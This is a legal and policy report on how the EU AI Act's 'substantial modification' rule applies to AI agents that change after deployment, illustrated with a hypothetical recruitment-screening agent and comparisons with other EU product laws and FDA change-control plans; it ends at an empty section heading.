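# Substantial modification under the EU AI Act, and tracing the decisions of AI agents that change after deployment

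## How the AI Act treats a high-risk system before and after its release

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans a few practices, imposes few or no duties on most AI software, and applies its strictest product rules to "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams. Before releasing such a system, a company must show that the system meets a list of requirements. If someone later makes a "substantial modification" (roughly, a change that was not foreseen in the first check and that either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose), the system must be checked again.

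The rule is harder to apply to AI agents than to a program whose maker releases a new version. AI agents carry out tasks of many steps with little human involvement, and their behaviour can change in use because they keep notes, call other software and work in changing surroundings. An employer may find that its agent ranks applicants differently in June than it did in January, though nobody issued an update. This raises the questions of whether the law treats the change as a modification, and whether anyone can work out afterwards why a particular applicant was ranked near the bottom. *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, gives the difficulty of explaining an AI system's decisions as a reason for the law, and uses a hiring decision as an example.

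### Systems, models and who answers for them

The Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose AI models separately. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions (European Commission, *Article 3*). The definition says that a system may show "adaptiveness after deployment", so it includes systems that change once they are in use. A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks, as the large language models behind chatbots do. The model is a component, and someone has to add at least an interface to make it a system that people can use.

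An AI agent and the model it runs on often come from different companies. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a compliance guide for companies that build agents, points out that the Act regulates the two separately. The model's maker has duties under Chapter V, and the agent's maker has duties under Chapter III if the agent is high-risk.

Most of the law's duties fall on providers and deployers, two roles that Bundesnetzagentur, the German network regulator, defines for companies. A provider develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, for money or free of charge. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. A vendor that sells a screening tool is a provider, and a shop chain that buys and uses it is a deployer. A company that builds a tool for its own staff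 is both. An applicant screened with one of these tools is neither. A deployer can also become a system's provider by changing it enough.

### What makes a system high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways for a system to be high-risk. The first applies when the AI is a product, or a safety component of a product, regulated by a law listed in Annex I of the Act, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. Some medical devices meet these conditions. The second depends on what the system is used for. Annex III lists particular uses in eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and border control. Recruitment, for example, is listed under employment in point 4(a).

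Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, including the context and conditions of that use. The provider makes this judgement itself, subject to oversight by national authorities. In the Commission's draft interpretation, a clause in the terms of service that rules out high-risk uses does not help if the rest of the provider's material promotes them. A product marketed for almost any use, without consistent limits, also counts as intended for high-risk uses.

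Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category either. The European Commission reasons that human involvement does not change a system's purpose, and that the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Article 6(3) exempts systems listed in Annex III that do only minor work: narrow procedural tasks, preparatory tasks, improving work a person has already finished, or looking for patterns in past decisions. Systems that profile people cannot use this exemption.

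In the European Commission's draft examples for recruitment, a tool that scores candidates and produces a "top 5" is high-risk even though recruiters can override it, because its scores are a primary input to their decision. A tool that only finds interview slots in people's calendars is exempt because it has no part in choosing anyone.

### One check, then release

Before release, the provider of a high-risk system carries out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 of the Act. These cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, logging, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider of a recruitment system does this assessment itself. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies, according to a recital (an explanatory paragraph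 before the articles) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act this summer.

The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE marking, registers the system in an EU database and releases it. In legal terms, the provider "places the system on the market" when it first supplies the system in the EU, or "puts it into service" when it supplies the system for first use or starts using it itself. Under the draft guidelines, the system must comply at that moment, whether or not anyone has begun to use it.

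After release, the provider must keep collecting and analysing data on how the system performs, which the Act calls post-market monitoring. Deployers must monitor the system in use, and national authorities can demand documents and order a correction or withdrawal. If the system is substantially modified, Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, even if the current deployer continues to use it (European Union, 2024).

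The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems are product-safety law. The EU has regulated toys, lifts and medical devices in much the same way for decades: the manufacturer checks the product against common requirements, marks it and sells it, and authorities monitor the market for problems. This method assumes that the product in use is still the one the manufacturer tested. That is close enough to true for a lift, which wears in ways inspectors check for but does not start responding to passengers differently after a few months. The assumption is somewhat weaker for ordinary software because it gets updated, but somebody writes each update, releases it on a known date, and can ask beforehand whether it is a substantial modification.

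Nannini and colleagues, summarizing the legal scholarship, write that the Act assumes discrete products, static risks and fixed roles, and that AI agents don't fit these assumptions well because they adapt and delegate. That criticism is fair, but the drafters did anticipate part of the problem. The Act's definition of an AI system mentions adaptiveness, and Article 43 has a special rule for systems that continue to learn after release, which lets a provider assess certain changes in advance.

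Even that rule refers back to the initial assessment, as does everything else in the Act about modification. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes this assessment as the reference point for judging whether the provider foresaw a change. The paper was written for CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. This report uses Schnurr's phrase *assessed baseline* for everything the assessment covered: the system's purpose, configuration, performance and planned changes. For recruitment systems, the provider both writes the baseline and checks the system against it.

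### Dates, and the guidance that is still missing

The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The EU said it delayed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Other parts of the Act already apply, including the bans and the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system. But because the high-risk requirements have not been enforced yet, any account of how authorities will treat a modified system is a forecast.

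Systems that reach the market before the high-risk rules apply are exempt from them as long as their design remains unchanged. According to the amending regulation's recitals, once a provider has lawfully released one unit of a given type and model, the exemption also covers further units of it. A "significant change" to the design after the cut-off date ends the exemption and triggers all the obligations, including conformity assessment. This term is different from "substantial modification", and it applies to older systems that may never have had an initial assessment to compare the change against.

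The Commission has promised guidelines on substantial modification, which would help a good deal. Article 96 of the Act, as amended, requires it to issue guidelines on "the practical implementation of the provisions related to substantial modification" (European Commission, *Article 96*). It sets no deadline for these, whereas guidelines in the same list on how the Act fits with product law are due by 1 August 2027. The Commission's notice *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* included the subject in its programme, and in January its page *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026) referred to developing the guidance during 2026. In June, Schnurr still described the guidelines as forthcoming.

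As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have been published, even as a draft. The most recent guidance to reach consultation is a template for the fundamental-rights impact assessments that some deployers must carry out. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 24 November 2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments on it until 15 January 2027. Companies planning for December 2027 therefore have the Act, its recitals, some unfinished standards and the opinions of commentators. The classification guidelines of May 2026 help determine which systems are high-risk, but they came out as a draft and, by the Commission's account, are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

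### What an AI agent consists of

Nannini and colleagues define agents as systems that break a goal into steps, call outside tools, carry out the steps without asking permission for each one, change things outside themselves (such as by sending an email or editing a database), and adjust the plan based on the results. For tracing changes, it is more useful to list an agent's parts than its behaviors.

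An agent is built around a model, nearly always a general-purpose language model, which takes in and produces text. The provider writes standing instructions that go into the model with every task. Tools are other programs that the model can call, such as a calendar or a search engine. Memory is whatever the agent stores in one session and reads back in a later one. Permissions determine which tools the agent may use and what it may do with them.

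These parts work in a loop. Ordinary software around the model combines the instructions, the task and any relevant notes from memory into one long text and passes it to the model. The model produces either an answer or a request to use a tool. In a well-designed agent, the software checks that request against the permissions before running the tool, so the limits hold whatever the model requests. The software then adds the result to the text and runs the model again. The loop repeats until the task is done, and the agent may then write something to memory. Anything in the text can affect the model's output, so a new note or a changed search result can alter the agent's behaviour even when the model itself has not changed.

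The Act has no legal category of "agent". The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its public service desk, states that the existing definitions are sufficient. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model, and it usually has an interface, which makes it an AI system. The Act's existing rules for systems and models therefore apply to agents. In the same answer, the Commission describes its thinking about agents as "only preliminary". Uuk reports that in November 2026 a forum that advises on the Act was still discussing agents as one possible topic for its future work.

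A provider cannot avoid high-risk status by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts, and on this point the draft classification guidelines do address agents directly. The European Commission treats components that together serve a high-risk purpose as a single system, including agents that coordinate through linked actions. A part that would be exempt by itself loses the exemption if the whole system influences key aspects of the decision. Functions stay outside the high-risk system only if they are genuinely separable and do not feed into the judgement of an individual case.

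### The screening agent

The example from here on is a hypothetical recruitment agent, adapted from Schnurr's imagined case of a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The agent's memory and tools are additions to that case. A software vendor is the provider, the retailer is the deployer, and a third company supplies the model. The vendor releases the agent in January 2028, after the rules for Annex III uses begin to apply, so the agent does not fall under the grace period. The vendor's first conformity assessment covered the following:

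| Element | Assessed baseline |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Ranking outside applicants for entry-level shop jobs against a written competency profile, for recruiters who decide whom to interview, and booking those interviews |
| Model | One fixed version of a general-purpose language model, with no further training by the vendor |
| Instructions | The vendor's text, including the competency profile, the weight of each criterion and the cut-off score for the shortlist |
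| Tools | The retailer's database of applications, the recruiters' calendars, and email for interview invitations |
| Memory | A file of notes, empty at release; the agent reads it when a session starts and may add to it when the session ends |
| Permissions | The agent may read applications, record scores, and book interviews with candidates whom a recruiter has approved; it may not reject anyone or edit its own instructions |
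| Performance | Results on a fixed set of test applications, with differences between men and women and between age groups |

Any changes that the vendor planned and assessed in advance belong to the baseline as well.

The agent is high-risk because it ranks candidates. Its calendar function would be exempt as a separate product, but here it is one step in a process that begins with the ranking, so the same rules apply to it. The recruiter's approval counts towards human oversight but does not change the classification.

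The agent's notes can affect its scores in ways the vendor did not test, because the vendor ran its tests with the notes file empty. For example, a recruiter might remark during a session that the last few hires left because they could not work weekends. The agent writes this down, and from the next session on, the model produces its scores from text that includes the remark.

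## What the Act calls a substantial modification

Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification in a single sentence. The amendments of July 2026 left that sentence alone, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, makes plain. Taken apart, a substantial modification is:

- a change to an AI system
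- after the provider has placed it on the market or put it into service
- that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and
- that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements of Articles 8 to 15 or modifies the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it.

On the usual reading, which Schnurr adopts, a change must meet the first three conditions and have at least one of the fourth's two alternative effects, which lawyers call "limbs". A vendor that turns its applicant-ranking agent into a tool for choosing staff for promotion has modified the agent's purpose, even if every test result stays the same. A vendor that keeps the purpose but installs a less accurate model may have affected compliance.

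### A change to the system, after release

Schnurr proposes that the Commission's guidance should list the layers where a change can happen: the model, the system around it (tools, data sources, instructions), the safeguards such as output filters, and the organisation, including who oversees the system. The first three fit the Act's wording easily. The organisational layer fits less well, because the Act defines an AI system as "machine-based". If the retailer cuts the time its recruiters spend on each shortlist from ten minutes to one, human oversight gets weaker but the machine stays the same. The purpose limb may cover that change better, since a system's intended purpose includes its context and conditions of use. The wording also leaves open whether a shift in behaviour that nobody deliberately caused is a "change".

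Anything the vendor altered before January 2028 is ordinary development, and the first assessment covers the result. The distinction is less clear in live testing, where companies often send a small share of real work to a new version and compare its results with the old version's. Schnurr points out that one could describe such a test either as research on the new version or as use of a modified system, and the second description could require a new assessment. The Act's exemption for research and testing ends at release and excludes testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 provides a separate route for testing high-risk systems in those conditions, which requires a test plan, registration, official oversight and the informed consent of the people involved. If the vendor let a new model rank one applicant in twenty, and recruiters acted on the ranking, it would be hard to call the exercise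 research, because the ranking would affect whether those applicants got an interview.

The third condition refers to the provider's assessment, so a change does not count as foreseen just because the retailer had it in mind when buying the agent.

### What it means for compliance to be "affected"

Suppose the vendor shortens the agent's instructions to save money, and the scores shift a little. Whether this edit affects compliance depends on what "affects" means. It could mean that the agent no longer meets one of the requirements. It could mean that the agent may still meet them all, but the January test results no longer show it. Or it could mean that the edit has some influence, however small, on something the requirements cover.

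The text gives some support to the narrow meaning, lost compliance. Article 3(23) covers changes as a result of which compliance "is affected", which suggests an effect that has already happened. Recital 128 is looser. As quoted in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026), it covers any change that "may affect the compliance" of the system. A recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it, so a provider could argue that the drafters would have put "may" in the article if they had meant it. There is also a practical argument for the narrow meaning. Schnurr warns that a very broad interpretation would discourage companies from improving their systems, and wants routine changes to stay outside the rule.

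But the narrow meaning is hard to reconcile with the Act's requirement of a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. A provider that already knew its system had failed a requirement would need to repair or withdraw the system, not reassess it. A provider that did not know would have to test the system to find out whether it needed a new assessment. Recital 128's examples, a change of operating system and a change of software architecture, also count against the narrow meaning. Neither change breaks a requirement in itself, but both make the old test results a poor guide to the new system.

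The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's cybersecurity law for hardware and software products, has a definition of substantial modification with nearly the same structure. The European Commission's *CRA draft guidance* on it gives two examples involving a computer server. In the first, the manufacturer replaces faulty memory with a faster part, and the server is not substantially modified because its performance stays within what the original risk assessment considered. In the second, the repair changes how the server carries out its core functions in a way the manufacturer had not considered. The Commission treats this server as substantially modified because the new behaviour is "potentially affecting" compliance, even though nobody in the example has found a breach.

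The loosest meaning, any influence at all, is too broad for AI agents. Every edit to an agent's instructions may change some output, so every edit would require a new assessment. Schnurr suggests that guidance should focus on changes that "significantly" affect either the system's performance or properties such as bias and robustness. That threshold is sensible, but the word "significantly" does not appear in Article 3(23).

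Under the intermediate meaning, which seems the best fit, a change affects compliance when the evidence from the first assessment no longer supports the provider's declaration on at least one requirement. This meaning gives the new assessment a purpose and accounts for the recital's examples. It also takes fairly little work to apply at first, because the vendor can rerun its fixed set of test applications after each edit and start the full procedure only when the results no longer match the January documents. However, no court or authority has confirmed this interpretation, and a cautious provider would plan for the looser one.

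### Whether an improvement counts

Article 3(23) does not limit substantial modifications to changes for the worse. Schnurr calls the definition "direction-neutral" and notes that a substantial modification could take a system out of the high-risk category. A vendor therefore cannot rule out a substantial modification just by showing that its agent has become more accurate.

Overall accuracy can also rise while accuracy for one group falls. Suppose the vendor's test set holds 1,000 applications, 800 from people under fifty and 200 from people over fifty, and the agent originally scores 80% of each group correctly. After an update, it scores 88% of the younger group and 70% of the older group correctly, which raises overall accuracy to 84.4%. The assessed baseline included differences between age groups, so the January evidence no longer describes the agent.

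Improving one AI system can also cause problems in another that depends on it. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's surgical risk and a second, from another vendor, uses that estimate to set the threshold for its ward alarms. The first vendor recalibrates its system on newer data, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives scores distributed differently from those its vendor tested, and it may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Because the recalibration was part of a plan declared in advance, it is probably not a substantial modification of the first system, and the Act has no obvious way to identify a modification of the chain as a whole.

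The *CRA draft guidance* states that a better-performing replacement part is not in itself a substantial modification. It becomes one only if the difference in performance or operation affects compliance, or changes the purpose in a way the risk assessment did not cover. By this test, a faster database search in the screening agent would not be a substantial modification, provided it returns the same applications.

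### Whether a planned change of purpose is excused

The definition's grammar leaves a doubt about how its parts combine. Write U for "the provider did not foresee the change", A for "compliance is affected" and P for "the assessed purpose is modified". The sentence has the order U *and* A *or* P, without brackets. It can mean

U and (A or P),

in which case a foreseen change of purpose is excused, or

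(U and A) or P,

in which case every change of purpose counts, foreseen or not.

The second version fits the grammar better. The nearest available subject for "results in a modification" is the "which" that introduces "is not foreseen or planned", so the purpose limb is an alternative to everything before it. Recital 128 also supports this version, because it mentions a change of intended purpose separately and doesn't require that the change be unforeseen.

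The history of the concept supports the first reading. The Commission's 2022 *Blue Guide*, a handbook on EU product rules, refers to a product whose purpose has been modified in a way the initial risk assessment did not foresee. According to Recital 128, the Act's rule is in line with the notion already common in product law. Schnurr's paraphrase likewise applies the condition to both limbs. The Court of Justice would also compare the other language versions, which have equal authority.

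In practice, the two versions rarely lead to different results, because the purpose limb concerns the purpose "for which the AI system has been assessed". If the vendor tested its agent in January both for ranking outside applicants and for ranking staff for promotion, the second use is part of the assessed purpose, and starting it is not a modification. The versions give different results only when the vendor wrote "promotions, from 2029" in its plans but did not test that use. Even then, Article 3(23) refers to changes foreseen *in* the conformity assessment, which must demonstrate that the system meets the requirements, and a line in a product plan does not demonstrate this. On that argument, the untested use is a substantial modification under either version.

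### A new system and a new assessment

Recital 128 treats a substantially modified system as a new AI system, and Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment for it. In July the European Union replaced Article 43(3), which deals with AI in regulated products, but left Article 43(4) in place. The vendor of the screening agent would carry out the new assessment itself, as it did the first.

The assessment covers the whole system, but it may take much less work than the first one. Schnurr reports that, under the *Blue Guide*, a manufacturer need not repeat tests or write new documents for aspects that the modification does not affect. If the vendor adds a second email provider for interview invitations, its tests of the ranking should remain valid, but if it replaces the language model, it is difficult to name any aspect of the agent's behaviour that the change clearly does not affect.

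Since the modified system is legally a new one, its new assessment presumably becomes the baseline for the next change. A series of small changes without a new assessment is harder to judge. Suppose the vendor edits the instructions every month, and each edit lowers the share of older applicants on the shortlist by half a percentage point. After a year the share has fallen by six points, though no single edit looked important. Article 3(23) refers to "a change" in the singular, which suggests judging each edit alone. But it also takes the initial assessment as the point of comparison, which suggests comparing the agent in December with the one assessed in January. Only that comparison would reveal the six-point fall. Schnurr proposes a similar safeguard, a periodic check on whether minor updates have added up to a substantial modification, but acknowledges that it would add to companies'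 compliance work.

### The same idea in other product laws

The Act took the concept from older law, and the neighbouring definitions differ in ways that matter for AI.

| Rule | What has to change | Is a different or greater risk necessary? | Does foresight excuse the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 3(23) | Compliance, or the assessed purpose | No | Yes for compliance, arguable for purpose |
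| *Blue Guide* (2022) | Performance, purpose or type | Yes | Yes |
| Machinery Regulation, Article 3(16) | The machine's safety | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 3(30) | Compliance, or the assessed purpose | Not in the definition, though a recital refers to altered risk | Not in the definition, but yes in the recital and the guidance |
| AI Act, Article 111(2) | The design, significantly | No | No |

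The *Blue Guide* treats a changed product as new when it meets three criteria together: the change alters its original performance, purpose or type in a way the initial risk assessment did not foresee; the product now poses a different kind of hazard or a greater risk than before; and someone makes it available or, where the relevant law covers this, puts it into service. Schnurr adds that the guide has a parallel test for software and lets companies treat updates that do not affect compliance as maintenance. Because all three criteria must be met, a new purpose alone does not make a product new under the guide, but it is enough for a substantial modification under Article 3(23). That suits a law that also protects fundamental rights, since a system that ranks staff for promotion poses no more physical danger than one that ranks applicants.

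The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, makes a similar idea binding law. In Ferrario's summary, its definition covers a change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk. This definition has become more important for AI since the summer, when the European Union moved machinery to a part of Annex I to which only a few of the AI Act's provisions apply, not including Article 43. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. A company that updates the AI safety system of an industrial robot will therefore use the machinery definition, under which a change that only improves safety is not a substantial modification.

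The closest parallel to the AI Act's definition is in the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), whose main obligations start on 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's rules for recruitment systems. The CRA's definition has the same two parts but omits the words about foresight, which come from a recital instead. Under that recital, a product is substantially modified when a change alters the level of cybersecurity risk in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not consider. Two examples in the *CRA draft guidance* show how much depends on that assessment, since both end with software that controls factory machines. In the first, a manufacturer sells a dashboard that displays data from the machines and later adds the ability to control them. This is a substantial modification because the dashboard has gone from informing people to operating equipment. In the second, a manufacturer sells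 a monitoring system with its control functions built in but switched off, having assessed the risks of turning them on and designed an operator override. Switching them on later falls within the draft's category of foreseen features, which it does not regard as substantial modifications.

The Commission adopted the final guidance on 27 July 2026. It is not binding and contains 67 practical examples, according to the Commission's announcement, *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The law firm SKW Schwarz reports that the final version still includes an example of a display system that gains control of machines. The guidance also lists factors for judging an update, including whether it adds interfaces, communication channels or external dependencies, and whether it makes new kinds of attack possible. Giving the screening agent a web search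 tool would meet the first of these. The list would not help assess an update that made the agent unfair to older applicants, because unfairness is not a cybersecurity risk. Schnurr, writing about the draft, considers its method more useful for the AI Act than its thresholds, which seems right.

### Systems released before the rules apply

The exemption for older systems, in Article 111(2), has its own test, "significant changes in their designs". In July the European Union replaced the paragraph's fixed date with a reference to the new starting dates but kept the test. Even if their designs have not changed, older systems are subject to the Act's bans, and providers and deployers of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

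Unlike Article 3(23), this test does not mention compliance, intended purpose or foresight, so the two can give opposite answers. Suppose two vendors release identical screening agents, one in November 2027 and the other in January 2028. Both later start offering their agent for promotion decisions, using settings it already had. The January agent now has a modified purpose and needs a new assessment. The November agent's design has arguably not changed, so its vendor can argue that it is still exempt. Later, both vendors replace the language model, as they had always planned to do. The January vendor may not need a new assessment, because it assessed the replacement in advance. The November vendor has no earlier assessment that could have covered the replacement, and a new model looks very much like a significant change of design.

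The Act does not define "design" or "significant". The amending regulation's explanation is slightly inconsistent, because it protects further copies of an older system "as long as the design" stays unchanged, but then ends the protection only on a significant change. The article itself requires a significant change, and it prevails over the explanation. Schnurr recommends the EU's guidance on software changes in medical devices as a model for the Commission's work on substantial modification. That guidance concerns a transitional rule for devices certified under earlier directives, so it may be even more useful for Article 111(2).

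The Cyber Resilience Act is less strict than the AI Act about older products. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final guidance, reports that substantially modifying a product from before the cut-off date does not oblige anyone to bring the entire product into compliance. Under the AI Act, a significant change means the whole system must comply, which gives the November vendor a good reason to leave an ageing agent unchanged.

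### When an updated system is still the same system

If a substantial modification produces a new system, a lesser change must leave the old one in existence. Ferrario, a philosopher at the University of Zürich, argues that the Act therefore depends on judgements about identity, because providers and authorities have to decide whether an updated system is still the one that passed the assessment. The Act sets a condition under which a system stops being the same system, but does not fully define what makes it the same.

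The problem is a version of the Ship of Theseus, the old puzzle about a ship whose planks are replaced one by one. Ferrario starts from an answer by the philosophers Massimiliano Carrara and Pieter Vermaas, who hold that the identity of a man-made object depends on what its makers designed it to do and on the setting in which people use it, more than on its parts. For AI systems he describes the setting in terms of trustworthiness. A system has a *trustworthiness profile*, meaning the documented commitments that determine when it is working properly, such as commitments on accuracy, fairness and explanation. It also has a *trustworthiness level*, which summarises how well it meets them at a given time. Writing F for the function, P for the profile and L for the level, a system at time t₁ is the same system at time t₂ if and only if

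F(t₁) = F(t₂), P(t₁) = P(t₂) and L(t₁) = L(t₂).

The first two parts correspond closely to the Act. The function matches the intended purpose, and the profile roughly matches the high-risk requirements as the provider specifies them for its own system. The third part has no direct counterpart in Article 3(23), though Ferrario points to several provisions that call for measured performance.

He tries the criterion on an invented case. A hospital's emergency department uses an AI system to sort patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease, most severe among older people, makes the patients unlike those in the training data. For about a month, the provider retrains the model overnight. It also introduces different fairness constraints and adds explanations such as "if this patient were ten years older, the priority would be high". Meanwhile, the hospital's engineers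 make their own changes. Clinicians notice that the explanations have become useless because they are effectively the same for different patients. The provider insists that it is still the same system and that its accuracy is stable. The answer matters a good deal because the provider has sold the system to twelve institutions.

Ferrario concludes that the system is no longer the same system, unless the provider had settled these changes in advance and the level is robust to the drop in accuracy. His reasons are that the new constraints and explanations alter the profile and that the retraining probably reflects a lower level. The second reason does not fit the case well, because accuracy did not drop. The first is enough under his criterion, but it may not hold if the provider had already committed to treating age groups equally, since a new technique for doing so changes the software but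 not the commitment. Article 3(23) leads to the same result more directly, because after a month of unplanned retraining on a different population, the original test results no longer describe the system.

Taken literally, the requirement that levels be equal is far too strict. If the level is a number with three decimals, a system that moves from 0.912 to 0.911 becomes a different system, and it becomes the original again if it returns to 0.912. Even an improvement would make it a different system. Ferrario recognises that small deviations would cause needless alarms, and proposes dividing the possible results into a few *plateaus*, such as high, medium and low. The level then changes only when the result crosses into another plateau, which is when to consider a new assessment.

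Plateaus catch gradual drift better than a rule that tolerates any change smaller than a fixed amount. If the vendor compares each version with the previous one and accepts differences of up to 0.01, twenty acceptable steps can lower the score by 0.2. Plateau boundaries stay where they are, so small steps eventually cross one. But the boundaries are somewhat arbitrary, since two nearly identical versions can fall on different sides of one while a larger change inside a plateau is not flagged.

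Combining everything into one level is the weaker part of the proposal. Under the Act, a system has to meet each requirement, so better accuracy does not make up for worse treatment of older applicants. Ferrario, however, would tolerate a temporary decline in one dimension if the others remain high. A provider could fix this by setting a minimum for each dimension, which multi-dimensional plateaus allow. But it would still choose the boundaries itself, and for recruitment systems no outside body would check them before release. Ferrario does want providers to declare and justify these choices in a standard format that authorities can audit.

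Ferrario also asks when two systems in use at the same time count as one. If the triage system fails in one hospital, the authorities have to know whether the other eleven customers have the same system and need the same correction. The vendor of the screening agent would face the same question as soon as it had a second customer, because each copy of the agent would build up its own notes. His test is again whether the systems have equal function, profile and level. He finds no such test in the Act for systems like these, which fall outside the older product laws. A month after he presented the paper, the European Union made the exemption for older systems depend on whether a unit is of the "same type and model" as one already released, but did not define the phrase.

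## Changes foreseen in the first assessment

A provider can avoid a new conformity assessment for a future change by describing and assessing the change before release. The second sentence of Article 43(4) allows this for high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. A change to such a system and its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider pre-determined it at the initial conformity assessment and described it in the technical documentation, the file of evidence that providers of high-risk systems must compile.

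### What the provider has to write down

Annex IV of the Act lists the contents of that file. Under point 2(f), the provider must include "a detailed description of pre-determined changes to the AI system and its performance" and explain the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant. Under point 2(g), it must record its testing procedures, test data and metrics, and include signed and dated test reports that also cover the pre-determined changes. Recital 128 confirms that the provider must have assessed a change as well as planned it.

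A promise to "retrain the model regularly" would not meet these conditions, because it does not specify what the new model may do and gives the provider nothing to test. It is less clear how much detail is enough. Point 2(f) requires only a "detailed" description, and Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, note that the supporting guidance and harmonised standards are still evolving.

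Article 13 requires the provider to list pre-determined changes in the instructions for use, so the retailer in the screening example would know to expect them. Annex IV, point 6, requires the provider to describe the relevant changes it makes over the system's life, which lets an authority compare the planned changes with those actually made.

The exception covers changes to "the high-risk AI system and its performance" and does not mention purpose. A vendor therefore cannot easily rely on it for a planned move from ranking job applicants to ranking staff for promotion.

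### Whether the system has to keep learning

Recital 128 describes learning systems as ones that automatically adapt how they carry out their functions. A model that adjusts itself after every recruiter's decision fits that description. A model that the vendor's engineers retrain every month fits less well because it stays fixed between releases, and a planned switch to a different email provider does not fit at all.

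Scheduled updates seem to have the same protection as self-learning, though under a different provision. Article 3(23) excludes changes "foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" from the definition of substantial modification, at least where they affect compliance, and it applies to every high-risk system. If only learning systems could benefit, those words would have no effect for the rest. Point 2(f) is not limited to learning systems either. Schnurr treats Article 3(23) and the learning exception as separate routes. When a vendor replaces the underlying model, he asks whether the first assessment anticipated the update or whether the learning exception covers it.

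It is harder to say whether "foreseen" requires less than "pre-determined". Any vendor can foresee that its model supplier will release a newer version, even if the vendor has determined nothing about that version. But the change has to be foreseen in the assessment, which for recruitment systems is largely the provider's examination of its own technical documentation (Annex VI). That examination could hardly have foreseen a change that the documentation does not describe. A cautious provider would write one plan for both kinds of change, to the stricter standard.

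### The American model

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, has worked with such plans for longer. It proposed the "predetermined change control plan" in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application for each.

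The agency gave detailed recommendations in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The current version, issued under the same title in August 2025, keeps the same three-part structure. According to Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, it also includes a flowchart for deciding how to handle a modification. The guidance is not binding. A plan consists of:

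- a description of modifications, which lists each planned change and the performance expected after it
- a modification protocol, which sets out how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update
- an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

In the 2024 text, the FDA recommends that a plan cover a limited number of specific changes, each linked to its own test. The manufacturer should keep test data from the model's developers and compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version. The plan should also state whether updates will install automatically and whether all customers will get the same ones. The agency allows automatic updates but suggests setting limits on them. All changes must stay within the device's intended use, so under American law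 a plan cannot cover a change of purpose. The AI Act is unclear on this point.

In one of the agency's hypothetical examples, a patient monitor sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) stays within a set margin of the original. In one scenario, the retrained model meets these criteria, and the manufacturer may install it. In another, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new authorisation to advertise this ability, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

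Authorised plans can be narrow. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under the plan for Fibresolve, software for diagnosing a lung disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the test set. Before releasing the update, the developers also had to confirm that it performed no worse than the previous version for subgroups of patients.

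### Plans for medical devices in the EU

EU medical device law has no direct equivalent yet. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the Commission proposed adding change control plans, and describes such plans as already allowed under the AI Act. Parliament and the member states are still negotiating the proposal.

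In the meantime, manufacturers have joint guidance from the EU's AI Board and its Medical Device Coordination Group, issued in 2025 (MDCG 2025-6). According to Freyer and colleagues, it explains how a manufacturer can include the AI Act's requirements in its medical-device assessment, but the manufacturer must still satisfy both laws. An update covered by a plan accepted under the AI Act could therefore still be a "significant change" under device law. The group's older guidance on software changes does not resolve this, because it applies only to devices whose certificates predate the current regulation. Khan and Saeed use the American plan as their reference point instead, which is reasonable given how little else there is.

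### A retraining plan with numbers

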